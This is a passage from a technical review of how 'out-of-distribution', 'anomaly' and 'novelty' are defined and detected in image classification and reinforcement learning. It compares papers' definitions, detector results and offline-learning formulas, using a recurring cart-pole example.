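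The surveys also differ on the new breed, but this difference can be resolved by checking the label set. If the only class is "horse", Yang and colleagues do not count the new breed as a novelty because its label is familiar, just as an American hotdog is still a hotdog. The new breed is a novelty if the classes are breeds.

### A formula broader than its purpose

Yang and colleagues express semantic shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P is the training distribution and P′ is the distribution of the test samples. They mean that new classes appear, and they say that OOD samples should share no labels with the training data. But the formula also covers changes in how common the existing classes are. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs goes to a site where 90% of the animals are cats, P(Y) has changed, yet there is no image for it to reject. The camera's move to a darker site,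 described earlier, also raised the share of cats without introducing a new animal.

Other works use other conditions. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) counts any difference in the joint distribution P(X,Y) as OOD, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) requires a difference in P(X). *ClusterMine* (2025) defines semantic shift by sets of labels instead of their proportions, so that the OOD labels and the known labels have no member in common. The four conditions give different verdicts on simple cases:

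| Change since training | P(X,Y) differs | P(X) differs | P(Y) differs | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats rise from half the photographs to 90% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All photographs now come from night-time, with cats still at half | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Foxes appear in 10% of photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the foxes |
| The same newsletters arrive, but readers now regard them as spam | Yes | No | Yes | No |

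Only the last column identifies what OOD detectors in image classification should reject, and it applies to one image at a time. The first three columns compare whole distributions, so a "yes" there doesn't show which images are responsible.

The slip matters little in benchmarks, where researchers choose classes that do not overlap, but it could lead someone monitoring a deployed classifier to mistake a change in class proportions for a sign of unknown objects. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) repeats the formula. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* avoids the problem by using "label shift" for changes such as a reweighting of the classes and "semantic shift" only for novel classes.

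### Which distribution?

A more basic objection is that "out-of-distribution" means little until someone names the reference distribution, because a single photograph has no distribution of its own. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 training photographs were taken at night, so another night photograph is an ordinary sample of that camera's output. It is OOD only if the reference distribution is the camera's daytime output.

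Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining OOD as any difference in distribution. They warn that researchers may mistake progress on some kinds of OOD data for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Judging by their names, these types fit Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests fairly well. Speech with added noise is transformed, professional film reviews are related to amateur ones, the omitted message topics are a complement, and random noise is synthetic. A detector could easily do well on one type and badly on another.

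Yang and colleagues partly accept the point, since they ask for the distribution to be well defined for each application and then choose labels for most tasks. *Explanation Shift* goes further and uses separate terms for new data with OOD inputs, OOD predictions and OOD explanations, where an explanation describes how the model arrived at its outputs. Data can be OOD in one of these senses but not another. For example, if a camera's colours shift slightly, the inputs are OOD, but the classifier may still produce the same mix of answers.

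Mukhoti and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, define two kinds of OOD sample and use "distribution shift" only for the kind that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Most other authors use the phrase for both kinds.

### What the detectors measure

Specifying the distribution does not guarantee that a detector responds to it. Li and colleagues argue that the usual methods measure something other than whether an input came from another distribution. Detectors like the softmax baseline measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known label applies, and detectors that compare features measure whether the network represents an input unusually.

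Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. A good classifier should be unsure about them, although they are in-distribution. When Li and colleagues tested whether uncertainty-based detectors could tell these photographs from images of new classes, the detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. The same kind of detector did about as well as chance on images of striped textures, which are out-of-distribution, because the network was as confident about them as about familiar photographs.

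They also estimated how much information the features contain for telling ID from OOD images. They trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both, an advantage no real detector has. Its error is a rough floor for methods that use those features. The floor fell slowly as models got larger, and for the largest model they tested it was still above 5% on a benchmark of new classes close to ImageNet's.

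Three apparent remedies have problems of their own:

- **Measuring what the model has yet to learn.** One kind of uncertainty reflects limited training data and shrinks as data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs it would vanish, but foxes would still exist.
- **Adding an "anything else" class.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more.
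- **Modelling how probable each input is.** By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on p(x|OOD)/p(x), and p(x) supplies only the denominator. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve around 0, and it then sticks at values very close to 0. Each stuck reading has nearly the highest density possible, so this method would rate the broken sensor as more normal than a working one.

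These results make it hard to interpret a detector's score as the probability that an input is OOD. The same methods still reach high AUROCs on many benchmarks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pre-training generally helps, but it is hard to know in advance where a detector will work. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* found that the best of five detectors changed in 7 of the 13 deployment settings it compared. A detector that measures distance from clusters of features did well when the known classes formed compact clusters and worse on the broad range of classes in ImageNet.

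*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) questions whether the origin of an input is the right thing to detect. For safety, the user wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong, and the paper calls detecting such errors "out-of-model-scope detection". In its experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety and did not identify the best monitor for catching errors.

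One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments shows how much detecting OOD inputs can differ from detecting errors. Their speech network misclassified 29.7% of short audio frames from clean recordings and 30.4% from distorted ones, so the distortion hardly affected its accuracy. On the distorted and foreign-language recordings, the softmax detector had an average AUROC of 0.80, while a detector with an extra component trained to recognise artificial noise reached 0.97. The second detector was much better at OOD detection, but on the distorted recordings most of its additional alarms would be for answers about as reliable as usual.

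### The 2024 revision and current usage

Models trained on images together with text changed what "in-distribution" refers to. CLIP, the best known of them, can compare a photograph with any phrase, so a user can build a classifier by typing "cat" and "dog" without supplying any training photographs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines OOD images for these models as those that belong to none of the classes the user named.

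By this definition, a fox is OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier even if CLIP's original training data contained thousands of foxes. "Out-of-distribution" now means something like "not one of the listed classes", regardless of the training distribution. This differs considerably from Hendrycks and Gimpel's question, but it makes the intended answer clearer. The definition in words also avoids the class-proportion problem, although Miyai and colleagues still write the formula as an inequality between label distributions.

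They counted papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that used vision-language models for each of the five tasks:

| Task | Papers | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | 6 | Active |
| Semantic anomaly and novelty detection | 2 | Inactive |
| Open set recognition | 0 | Absorbed into OOD detection |
| OOD detection | 13 | Active |
| Outlier detection | 1 | Inactive |

They link the decline of one-class novelty detection to methods already scoring around 99% on common image benchmarks. Open set recognition lost its separate identity when OOD researchers adopted its practice of splitting one dataset's classes into known and unknown. Outlier detection had helped to clean large unlabelled datasets, but CLIP reduced the need for such datasets.

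The counts cover only image research with this type of model, so they provide little evidence about fraud detection or machine monitoring, which have their own long traditions of using "anomaly" and "outlier". Miyai and colleagues also say that the inactive fields have not necessarily ended, and that harder datasets could revive them.

Within image classification, "OOD detection" now usually means detecting images outside the known classes. *ClusterMine* accordingly describes the ideal detector as one that responds to semantic shift and ignores covariate shift. A minority view is that detectors should catch covariate shift too. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for this because covariate shift can make a network's output unreliable, and it tests detectors on that basis.

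*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) takes a position between these two. Covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task impossible, and there is no agreed point at which a model should stop generalising and flag the input. A model should still answer "cat" for a slightly dark photograph of a cat, but if the photograph is almost black, refusing to answer makes more sense, even though "cat" is still the correct label. This seems the most reasonable view for a deployed system, but it requires authors to specify which changes they want to detect, as this paper does.

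### The pole as a classification problem

The pole-balancing task has no object classes, but its controller resembles a classifier if X is the current reading and Y is the correct push, left or right. Yang and colleagues suggest that for many game-playing agents, "distribution" should refer to the inputs. The table therefore applies both their suggested definition and the usual one to the six changes.

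| Change | New class? | Does P(X) differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | No | Yes |
| Stronger gravity | No | Not at the first reading, but within a few steps |
| Larger starting angle | No | Yes |
| Weak motor | No | Not at the first reading, but within a few steps |
| Different reward | No | No, while the policy stays fixed |
| Policy update | No | Yes |

None of the six changes counts as OOD under the prevailing definition of OOD detection, because there are only two possible pushes and no change can add a third label. Most of them count under the input definition, but so does the policy update, which does not alter how the cart and the pole work. With stronger gravity or the weak motor, the same reading may also require a different push. This is a change in P(Y|X), which is neither a covariate shift nor the arrival of a new class.

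## The first detection papers in reinforcement learning, 2019 to 2022

Detectors designed for image classifiers did not transfer easily to agents. The softmax baseline needs a network that outputs class probabilities, but many agents rely on a network that estimates Q(s,a), the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s. This estimate is a single number with no fixed range, so there is no largest probability to check. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for a different score. They also had to build their own test, because reinforcement learning had no counterpart to the image sets that researchers used as OOD examples.

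Over the next three years, several groups built detectors and test environments. They chose different things for a detector to respond to, including an unfamiliar position on a grid, stronger gravity, a broken sensor and a picture from a different video game.

### Situations the agent has not met

Sedlmeier and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. They estimated it by giving the value network ten output "heads" and training each on a random part of the data. The heads' estimates tend to be close together for familiar cases and spread out for unfamiliar ones. For example, if three heads give estimates of 88, 90 and 92 for a familiar move, the variance is about 2.7, while estimates of 40, 75 and 95 for an unfamiliar move have a variance of about 517.

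In the 2019 test, an agent learned to cross a small grid from the left half to a goal in the right half. The OOD version swapped the two sides. Throughout training, the multi-headed networks gave higher uncertainty in the swapped grid than in the familiar one. Sedlmeier and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and measures how much its outputs vary. Dropout sometimes gave higher uncertainty in the familiar grid.

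A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), formally defines state-action pairs that the agent used in training as in-distribution and all other pairs as OOD. The definition does not depend on what happened after the action. Sedlmeier and colleagues also call the task "novelty detection" and model it as one-class classification.

The detector raises an alarm when the uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above its training average. If the uncertainty values in training were normally distributed, about 16% of them would be above this threshold.

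In the new tests, Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal on the grid by one to seven columns, or moved the landing pad in a simulated moon landing, without changing the rules of movement. They reported F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of OOD cases that set off an alarm). With the multi-headed networks, F1 on the grid ranged from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for a shift of five columns. The best score on the moon landing was 0.903. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 on the grid, with no clear relation to the size of the shift.

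If the normal and OOD sets are equally large, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667, only slightly below the 0.674.

The labels in this test also conflict with the definition. In training, the agent starts in columns 0 to 4 and the goal is in columns 7 to 11. The smallest shift changes these to columns 1 to 5 and 6 to 10. Each new range shares four of its five columns with the training range, so in 4/5 × 4/5 = 64% of the "OOD" episodes, the start and goal could also have occurred in training. A detector that correctly classified these episodes as familiar would score lower.

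### Changed physics and corrupted pictures

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define OOD samples as those that deviate from the training distribution, and use "anomalies" as a synonym. They also describe OOD detection as finding observations where the model is uncertain about its output. An input can fit one description but not the other, as with the striped textures in image classification.

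Their tests changed the environment more drastically than moving a goal would. In cart-pole, they tried 18 new values each for gravity, the cart's mass, the pole's mass and length, and the force of a push, ranging from a tenth of the default to ten times the default. They also changed the physics of a pendulum task. In the video game Pong, they kept the rules the same but corrupted the screen image with noise, blur or coarse pixels. All of these versions count as OOD, and the benchmark has no separate terms for changes to the physics and changes to the image.

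They compared dropout, ensembles of separately trained networks, and DropConnect, which switches off individual connections instead of whole units. Each method looks for unusual variation in the network's outputs. The main results list the best of several trials, which makes the detectors look more reliable than they were:

| Test | Method | Best AUROC | Mean of five trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, gravity 78.4 instead of 9.8 | DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.824 |
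| Cart-pole, gravity 98 instead of 9.8 | Ensemble | 0.833 | 0.772 |
| Cart-pole, pole length 2 instead of 0.5 | Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.883 |
| Pendulum, gravity 50 instead of 10 | Dropout | 0.727 | 0.661 |

The 0.824 came from five trials, with results ranging from 0.693 to 0.992. More severe changes were not always easier to detect. In Pong, the ensemble's best score fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as the blur became stronger.

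Gravity is not one of the network's inputs, so the detector can respond to a change in gravity only when the pole reaches a state for which the value estimates vary more. This may be why the mean is only 0.772 when gravity is ten times its normal strength.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested the detectors on versions where the trained agent had already failed. Their results therefore provide little evidence about changes that an agent can survive for a while, where a warning would be most useful.

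### Out-of-distribution dynamics

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, made the opposite choice and avoided changes that would make the agent fail soon afterwards, because they wanted detectors to raise an alarm before a disaster. They coined the term "out-of-distribution dynamics" (OODD) for a change over time in the dynamics of a process, compared with training. The full title of *DEEDEE* (2025) still uses the term.

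They trained an agent in each of seven simulated environments and recorded 10,000 normal runs per environment. For the tests, they introduced a change at a random time and left it in place until the end of the run. Sensor-injected anomalies corrupt the readings before they reach the agent. Dynamics-injected anomalies change how the environment behaves. For cart-pole, where a normal run earned 500, the changes had these effects on the average reward:

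| Group | Change in cart-pole | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor-injected | Random noise on a reading | 448.3 |
| Sensor-injected | A reading multiplied by 3 | 423.8 |
| Sensor-injected | Noise that grows with time | 438.0 |
| Sensor-injected | A reading stuck at zero | 429.1 |
| Dynamics-injected | Simulated wind from the left | 408.7 |
| Dynamics-injected | Simulated wind from the right | 409.3 |
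| Dynamics-injected | Gravity between 9 and 11 | 405.4 |
| Dynamics-injected | A different pole length or mass | 411.7 |

The simulated wind interferes with the agent's pushes. Danesh and Fern still count it as a change in dynamics, which fits the definition of an MDP because the same chosen action now leads to a different next state.

Their main detector predicts the agent's next reading from the earlier ones. It combines five networks with a memory of past readings. Each network draws eight predictions, and the anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the reading the agent receives.

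Averaged over four prediction methods, the AUROC in every environment was between 0.92 and 0.96 for anomalies injected into the sensors, but between 0.77 and 0.83 for anomalies injected into the dynamics. The dynamics anomalies also tended to reduce the reward more, so the more damaging anomalies were often harder to detect.

Cart-pole's equations of motion suggest why. Suppose the pole is leaning 3°. If a faulty sensor multiplies the angle by 3, the agent receives a reading of 9°. If gravity rises from 9.8 to 11 instead, the pole's angular velocity at the next step differs from its normal value by only about 0.12° per second. Some of the tests may have been even harder, because the range of gravity values, 9 to 11, includes the normal 9.8.

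However, comparing successive readings seems to help. On cart-pole, the main detector reached an AUROC of 0.84 for these mild changes in dynamics, slightly higher than the mean scores Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro obtained with gravity eight to ten times its normal strength. The comparison is rough because the 0.84 is an average over four kinds of change and the agents were different.

Predicting further ahead helped the detector catch slowly growing noise, which barely affects any single step, but made most other sensor faults harder to detect. A detector that predicts ten steps ahead also has to wait ten steps to check its prediction.

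Danesh and Fern used CUSUM, a cumulative-sum method from factory quality control, to turn scores into alarms. On cart-pole, the main detector took about five steps to detect a sensor fault, or a tenth of a second at the default step length. But it raised alarms in 17% of normal steps, which would mean about 85 false alarms in a full normal episode. Danesh and Fern wrote that false-alarm rates needed to fall by orders of magnitude.

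"Dynamics" has two meanings here. A stuck sensor counts as OODD because it changes the sequence of readings, even though the cart and pole still move by the same rules. Only the dynamics-injected group changes those rules, the transition dynamics. A reader told that a method "detects OOD dynamics" therefore can't tell whether it detects changes in physics or only broken sensors.

*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider et al., 2021) uses the MDP to describe disturbances in the environment. It was probably the first attempt to sort these terms by which element of the MDP changes. In the pole example, this separates cases that had been grouped together as "OOD". Stronger gravity and the weak motor change the transition dynamics, the larger starting angle changes the distribution of starting states, and the new reward changes the reward function. Describing sensor noise requires a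 partially observable MDP. The policy update doesn't change the MDP, because a policy is not part of the task.

### States beyond the policy's scope

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used "anomaly detection" as the general term and made OOD one kind of anomaly. For them, an abnormal state is one "beyond the scope of an RL policy". They distinguish three kinds, which they also call outliers:

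- **Random outliers** are normal observations with random noise added, as from measurement errors.
- **Adversarial outliers** are observations that someone has altered slightly to push the policy towards the action it considers worst.
- **OOD outliers** are observations from another environment. In the tests, these are screen images from a different Atari game.

The third kind uses a second dataset, as in image classification. An agent playing Breakout would be unlikely to see an image from Space Invaders mid-game.

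The detector also comes from image classification. Zhang and colleagues treat the policy as a classifier that assigns an action to each screen, so "move left" plays the role that "cat" would play for photographs. They take the features f(s) that the policy network computes for each state s and group them by the chosen action. For each action c, they calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group:

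M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

This distance gives less weight to differences in directions where normal states vary a lot. With a single feature, it is the square of the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the features in each group follow a bell-shaped distribution, a chi-squared table gives a threshold that at most about 5% of normal states should exceed.

They also tried a robust version that calculates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data. This avoids the problem in the earlier example of five readings, where the value of 50 enlarged the standard deviation used to judge it. In the Breakout tests below, half the states were normal and half were outliers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

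| Outliers | Accuracy, ordinary distance | Accuracy, robust distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weak random noise | 51.6% | 63.2% |
| Stronger random noise | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Very small adversarial change | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| Images from Asterix | 50.4% | 90.6% |
| Images from Space Invaders | 50.3% | 89.0% |

The ordinary detector was good at detecting tiny adversarial changes but rarely detected images from a different game, so whether it "detects anomalies" depends on the kind of anomaly. Even the robust version scored 46.4% when the agent was playing Asterix and the outliers came from Space Invaders.

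These figures are accuracies at one threshold, so they aren't comparable with the AUROCs in the other papers. A detector can have an accuracy of 50% even when it scores outliers higher than normal states, if the threshold is too high. The robust version seems to flag more states in general. In the racing game Enduro, its accuracy was 95.9% in five of six tests, which is what a detector would get if it caught every outlier and wrongly flagged about 8% of normal states.

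Zhang and colleagues also ran the detector while the agent was still learning. Because the agent reaches different states as its policy improves, they repeatedly refitted the detector to recent data. They therefore treated a policy update as a change in what is normal, not as an anomaly.

### Anomalies in a sequence of decisions

In *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022) asked what anomaly detection should mean for an agent. They defined it in general terms, as identifying data points that differ substantially from normality. Two of them, Thomy Phan and Claudia Linnhoff-Popien, had also worked on the papers by Sedlmeier and colleagues, but the new paper uses only the term "anomaly detection", not "OOD detection".

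Their main argument is that sequential decisions add complexity that images and text do not have. For example, a sensor on the pole might briefly get stuck at zero. The agent then pushes the wrong way, and by the time the sensor recovers, the pole is leaning 8°. That reading is accurate, and the cart and pole are working normally, but the state is unusual because of the earlier fault. A detector that checks each reading in isolation may flag the accurate 8° and miss the false zero, since an upright pole is common in training.

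The agent's actions therefore affect both an anomaly's consequences and which later readings are unusual. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* concludes from this argument and from Danesh and Fern's work that researchers should test detectors on whole trajectories instead of isolated inputs.

Müller and colleagues also connect anomaly detection with generalization and with lifelong reinforcement learning, in which an agent keeps learning as its tasks change. They expect non-stationarity, meaning change during the interaction, to be a main concern in future work. Non-stationarity makes "normal" harder to define. If a motor weakens over several months, the change may call for an alarm, or the agent may only need to adapt.

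As a first step towards a formal treatment, they use a block contextual MDP. A contextual MDP is a family of related tasks whose details depend on a context, such as the strength of gravity. In the block version, the agent's observations contain enough information to identify the underlying state. They can then define normality by a set of contexts instead of a single environment. For example, an engineer could treat gravity between 9 and 11 as normal and 14.7 as anomalous. Danesh and Fern's benchmark would count a change from 9.8 to 11 as an anomaly, so the set of normal contexts has to be explicit.

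The paper appeared in a track for new ideas and offers a research agenda more than a tested method. It calls the tests used at the time "overly simplistic" and ends with a list of practical requirements for future problems.

### The missing label space

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, trace these differences to the lack of a label space in reinforcement learning data. The image-classification surveys define semantic shift by changes in the labels. Without labels, researchers often use "OOD detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably, and some of their definitions conflict.

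An agent's data do contain quantities that a network can predict, and the early detectors used different ones:

| Work | Main terms | What the network predicts | What the tests count as abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | OOD, novelty | The value of an action | States from a grid or landing task with moved positions |
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro | OOD, anomaly | The value of an action | Observations from changed physics or corrupted images |
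| Danesh and Fern | OOD dynamics, anomaly | The next reading | Every step after a change to the sensors or dynamics |
| Zhang and colleagues | Anomaly, outlier | The action to take | Noisy or altered screens, and screens from other games |

None of these quantities works like a class label. The set of possible actions stays the same however strange the situation, and the policy chooses the action rather than receiving it as a correct answer with the data. After a policy update, the same state may move from the "left" group to the "right" group even though the environment hasn't changed.

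The definition of OOD as "a new label" doesn't apply to values and next readings, because they are numbers, not classes. The value of an action also depends on how well the agent acts afterwards. Covariate shift is hard to apply too, because it requires P(Y|X) to stay fixed, and someone first has to choose Y.

With no labels to rely on, each group defined abnormal cases by what it had changed in its simulator. This was practical for testing detectors, but the same word referred to different changes in different papers. In later definitions by Haider and colleagues (2023) and Nasvytis and colleagues (2024), the transition dynamics play the role that labels play in image classification.

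### The pole under two early definitions

The definitions by Sedlmeier and colleagues (2020) and by Danesh and Fern disagree on several of the six changes to the balanced pole:

| Change | Is the state-action pair absent from training? (Sedlmeier and colleagues) | Is it an OOD dynamics anomaly? (Danesh and Fern) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Only where the noise produces unfamiliar readings | Yes, sensor-injected |
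| Stronger gravity | Not at first, and later only if the pole reaches unfamiliar states | Yes, dynamics-injected |
| Larger starting angle | Yes, if the agent never met such a state in training | No |
| Weak motor | Not at first, as with gravity | Yes, dynamics-injected |
| Different reward | No | No |
| Policy update | No, if training covered the same positions and pushes | No |

The two definitions differ most clearly when gravity or the starting angle changes. Under stronger gravity, the agent can be in a familiar state and choose a familiar push, but the pole will move differently. Danesh and Fern count this as an anomaly from the first step. Sedlmeier and colleagues don't, because their definition doesn't include what happens after the action. With a larger starting angle, the pole moves by the same rules, so Danesh and Fern don't count this as an anomaly, even though the state may be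 new to the agent.

Whether the starting state is new depends on the whole training history. An agent that is still learning often drops the pole, so its data include many states in which the pole leans by up to 12°. But in most of those states the pole is already falling, so a state in which it leans 5° and is almost at rest may still be new.

The policy update shows that a detector's output can also conflict with its definition. The cart was more than 1 unit from the centre in 2% of the training steps, so those positions count as familiar under Sedlmeier and colleagues' definition. Their detector may still flag them, because value estimates tend to be more uncertain where data are sparse. Danesh and Fern's detector may also raise an alarm. It predicts the next reading from earlier readings, without taking the agent's push as input, and was trained on runs of the old policy. If the new policy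 pushes left where the old one pushed right, the prediction will be wrong even though the cart and the pole work as before.

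## Other meanings in exploration, offline learning and changing environments

Detection researchers treat novelty as a reason to raise an alarm. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) uses "anomaly detection", "outlier detection" and "novelty detection" as three names for finding cases that deviate from the majority. Researchers who study exploration instead reward the agent for finding novelty.

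### Novelty as something to seek

An agent that has found one way of earning reward may never try anything better. A common remedy is to pay it extra for reaching unfamiliar states. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) writes the reward used in training as

r = e + β × i

where e is the reward from the environment, i is the bonus and β sets the bonus's weight. The simplest bonus is i = 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s.

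Suppose the pole-balancing agent has taken 10,000 steps, with the cart more than 1 unit from the centre in 200 of them. If we count "near the centre" and "far from the centre" as two states, a step near the centre earns a bonus of 1/√9,800 = 0.010 and a step far from it earns 1/√200 = 0.071. A detector fitted to these steps might flag the far positions as strange, whereas the bonus encourages the agent to visit them. Those positions become less novel with each visit, and after another 9,600 steps far from the centre, the two bonuses are equal.

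*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this bonus as near-optimal for tasks with few enough states to count. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof that bonuses shrinking as fast as 1/N, without the square root, can't guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little. After 100 visits, 1/N has fallen to 0.01, while 1/√N is still 0.1.

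Counting fails for camera images, which almost never repeat exactly. The 2016 paper therefore introduced the pseudo-count. A model estimates the probability of an image, trains on that image once more and estimates again. If the probability rises by 20%, from 0.010 to 0.012, the pseudo-count is about 1/0.2 = 5 and the bonus is 1/√5 = 0.45. Training on a familiar image would hardly change its estimated probability, so its pseudo-count would be higher and its bonus lower.

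Rare observations don't always teach the agent anything. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies a count-based bonus of 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of earlier sightings of an observation. In its example, the agent can either inspect something or keep a display active that produces different labels. Over enough time, the display earns the larger bonus. Seeing 100 different labels once each would earn 100, while seeing one label 100 times would earn only about 18.6. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this weakness as the "noisy-TV problem", its usual name.

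Researchers can adapt the definition of novelty to the task. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains agents to explore software through its graphical interface. An action earns a reward of 1 if it runs program code the agent has not yet explored, and 0 otherwise. The record of explored code carries over between episodes, so the agent can't collect rewards by cycling through the same few screens. Novelty is harder to define for text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a language model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherently.

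### Offline learning and the actions missing from the log

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and can't try anything out during training. An action is OOD in a given state if the log has few or no examples of it there. For example, a log may contain 500 cases where the old policy pushed the cart left near the right edge, and none where it pushed right. A push to the right is then OOD in that state, although the log has many pushes to the right in other states.

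This is a problem because the value network still estimates a value for the missing action. If it estimates 120 for pushing right and 90 for pushing left, training will favour pushing right even if this would drive the cart off the track. An agent learning online would try the push, fail and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't test the estimate by trying the action.

Levine and colleagues call the resulting difference between the learned policy and the policy behind the log the key challenge of offline learning. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, derive its size from the probability of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in a run. With real dynamics p and learned policy π, this probability is

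P_real(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × π(aₜ|sₜ)

where μ is the distribution of starting states and ∏ multiplies the terms for all steps. The training data come from a data-collection policy π_c and dynamics q. These dynamics may differ from the real ones, because some offline methods learn a model of the environment and use it to generate extra runs. The same trajectory therefore has the training probability

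P_train(τ) = μ(s₀) × ∏ q(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × π_c(aₜ|sₜ)

Dividing the second expression by the first cancels μ and leaves two factors:

P_train(τ) / P_real(τ) = ∏ [q(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)] × ∏ [π_c(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)]

Luo and colleagues call the first product "model bias" and the second "policy shift". If the training data contain only real runs from the same environment, q equals p and the first product is exactly 1, but the second can still be far from 1. Suppose the old policy pushed left half the time and the new one pushes left with probability 0.9. A run with ten pushes to the left then has a ratio of (0.5/0.9)¹⁰, or about 0.003. Such a run is roughly 350 times rarer in the training data than under the new policy, even though the cart, the pole and the sensors have not changed.

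A ratio other than 1 in the first product doesn't prove that the environment has changed either, because an error in the learned model can also cause it. If the model gives each real next state only 95% of its true probability, the product over ten steps is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 even when the environment stays the same. Wibowo and colleagues make this point about the formula, and they also exclude ordinary policy updates from their definition of distributional shift.

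Other authors compare visitation instead of whole trajectories. When q equals p, Luo and colleagues show that training on the log effectively multiplies the reward for each state-action pair by

d_log(s,a) / d_π(s,a)

where d is the frequency with which each policy reaches the pair. If a well-rewarded pair makes up 5% of the log but 20% of the new policy's steps, its reward counts for only a quarter as much as it should. They conclude that the mismatch holds the new policy close to the old one. This is almost the opposite of the first problem, in which the agent overvalues actions outside the log. Their remedy includes a bonus for departing from the old policy, whereas many offline methods penalise such departures.

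*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) uses "distribution shift" for the difference between the old log and the data an agent collects once it starts acting. The shift can be severe when offline training has worked well. For example, an agent trained on a log of random movements may learn to run, so its new data look very different from the log. Inaccurate value estimates in these unfamiliar states can ruin the policy during further training.

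### Sorting OOD actions into good and bad

Some actions outside the log are improvements, so penalising all of them wastes opportunities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, built a method called DOSER to separate the two kinds. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. DOSER adds noise to an action a, asks the model to restore the action given the state s, and measures the error:

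E(s,a) = ‖a − restored a‖

The model restores typical logged actions well, so an action counts as OOD if its error exceeds a threshold. The threshold is a percentile of the errors on the logged actions. At the 95th percentile, for example, 5% of the logged actions would also count as OOD.

DOSER then uses a model to predict the state that would follow the OOD action. It classes the action as beneficial if this state resembles those in the log and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state after the best logged action, and as detrimental otherwise. Training lowers the value of detrimental actions and gives beneficial ones a bonus. The method's weak point is the state prediction, because the log hardly covers these actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model's accuracy.

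On nine standard datasets of simulated running, hopping and walking, DOSER averaged 93.2 on a normalised scale, and the best competing method averaged 93.0. A version of DOSER that penalised all OOD actions equally averaged about 91.6, so the sorting seems to help a little. These scores measure the final policy's performance and don't measure how accurately DOSER recognises OOD actions.

DOSER's action detector scores an action using only the state, the action and the log, so it does not detect changes in the environment. If gravity increased, the same push in the same state would get the same score. The detector's basic measurement, reconstruction error, is not specific to offline learning. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) also uses it to score unfamiliarity, in images of states, but adds the result to the agent's reward.

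### Novelty as a lasting change in the rules

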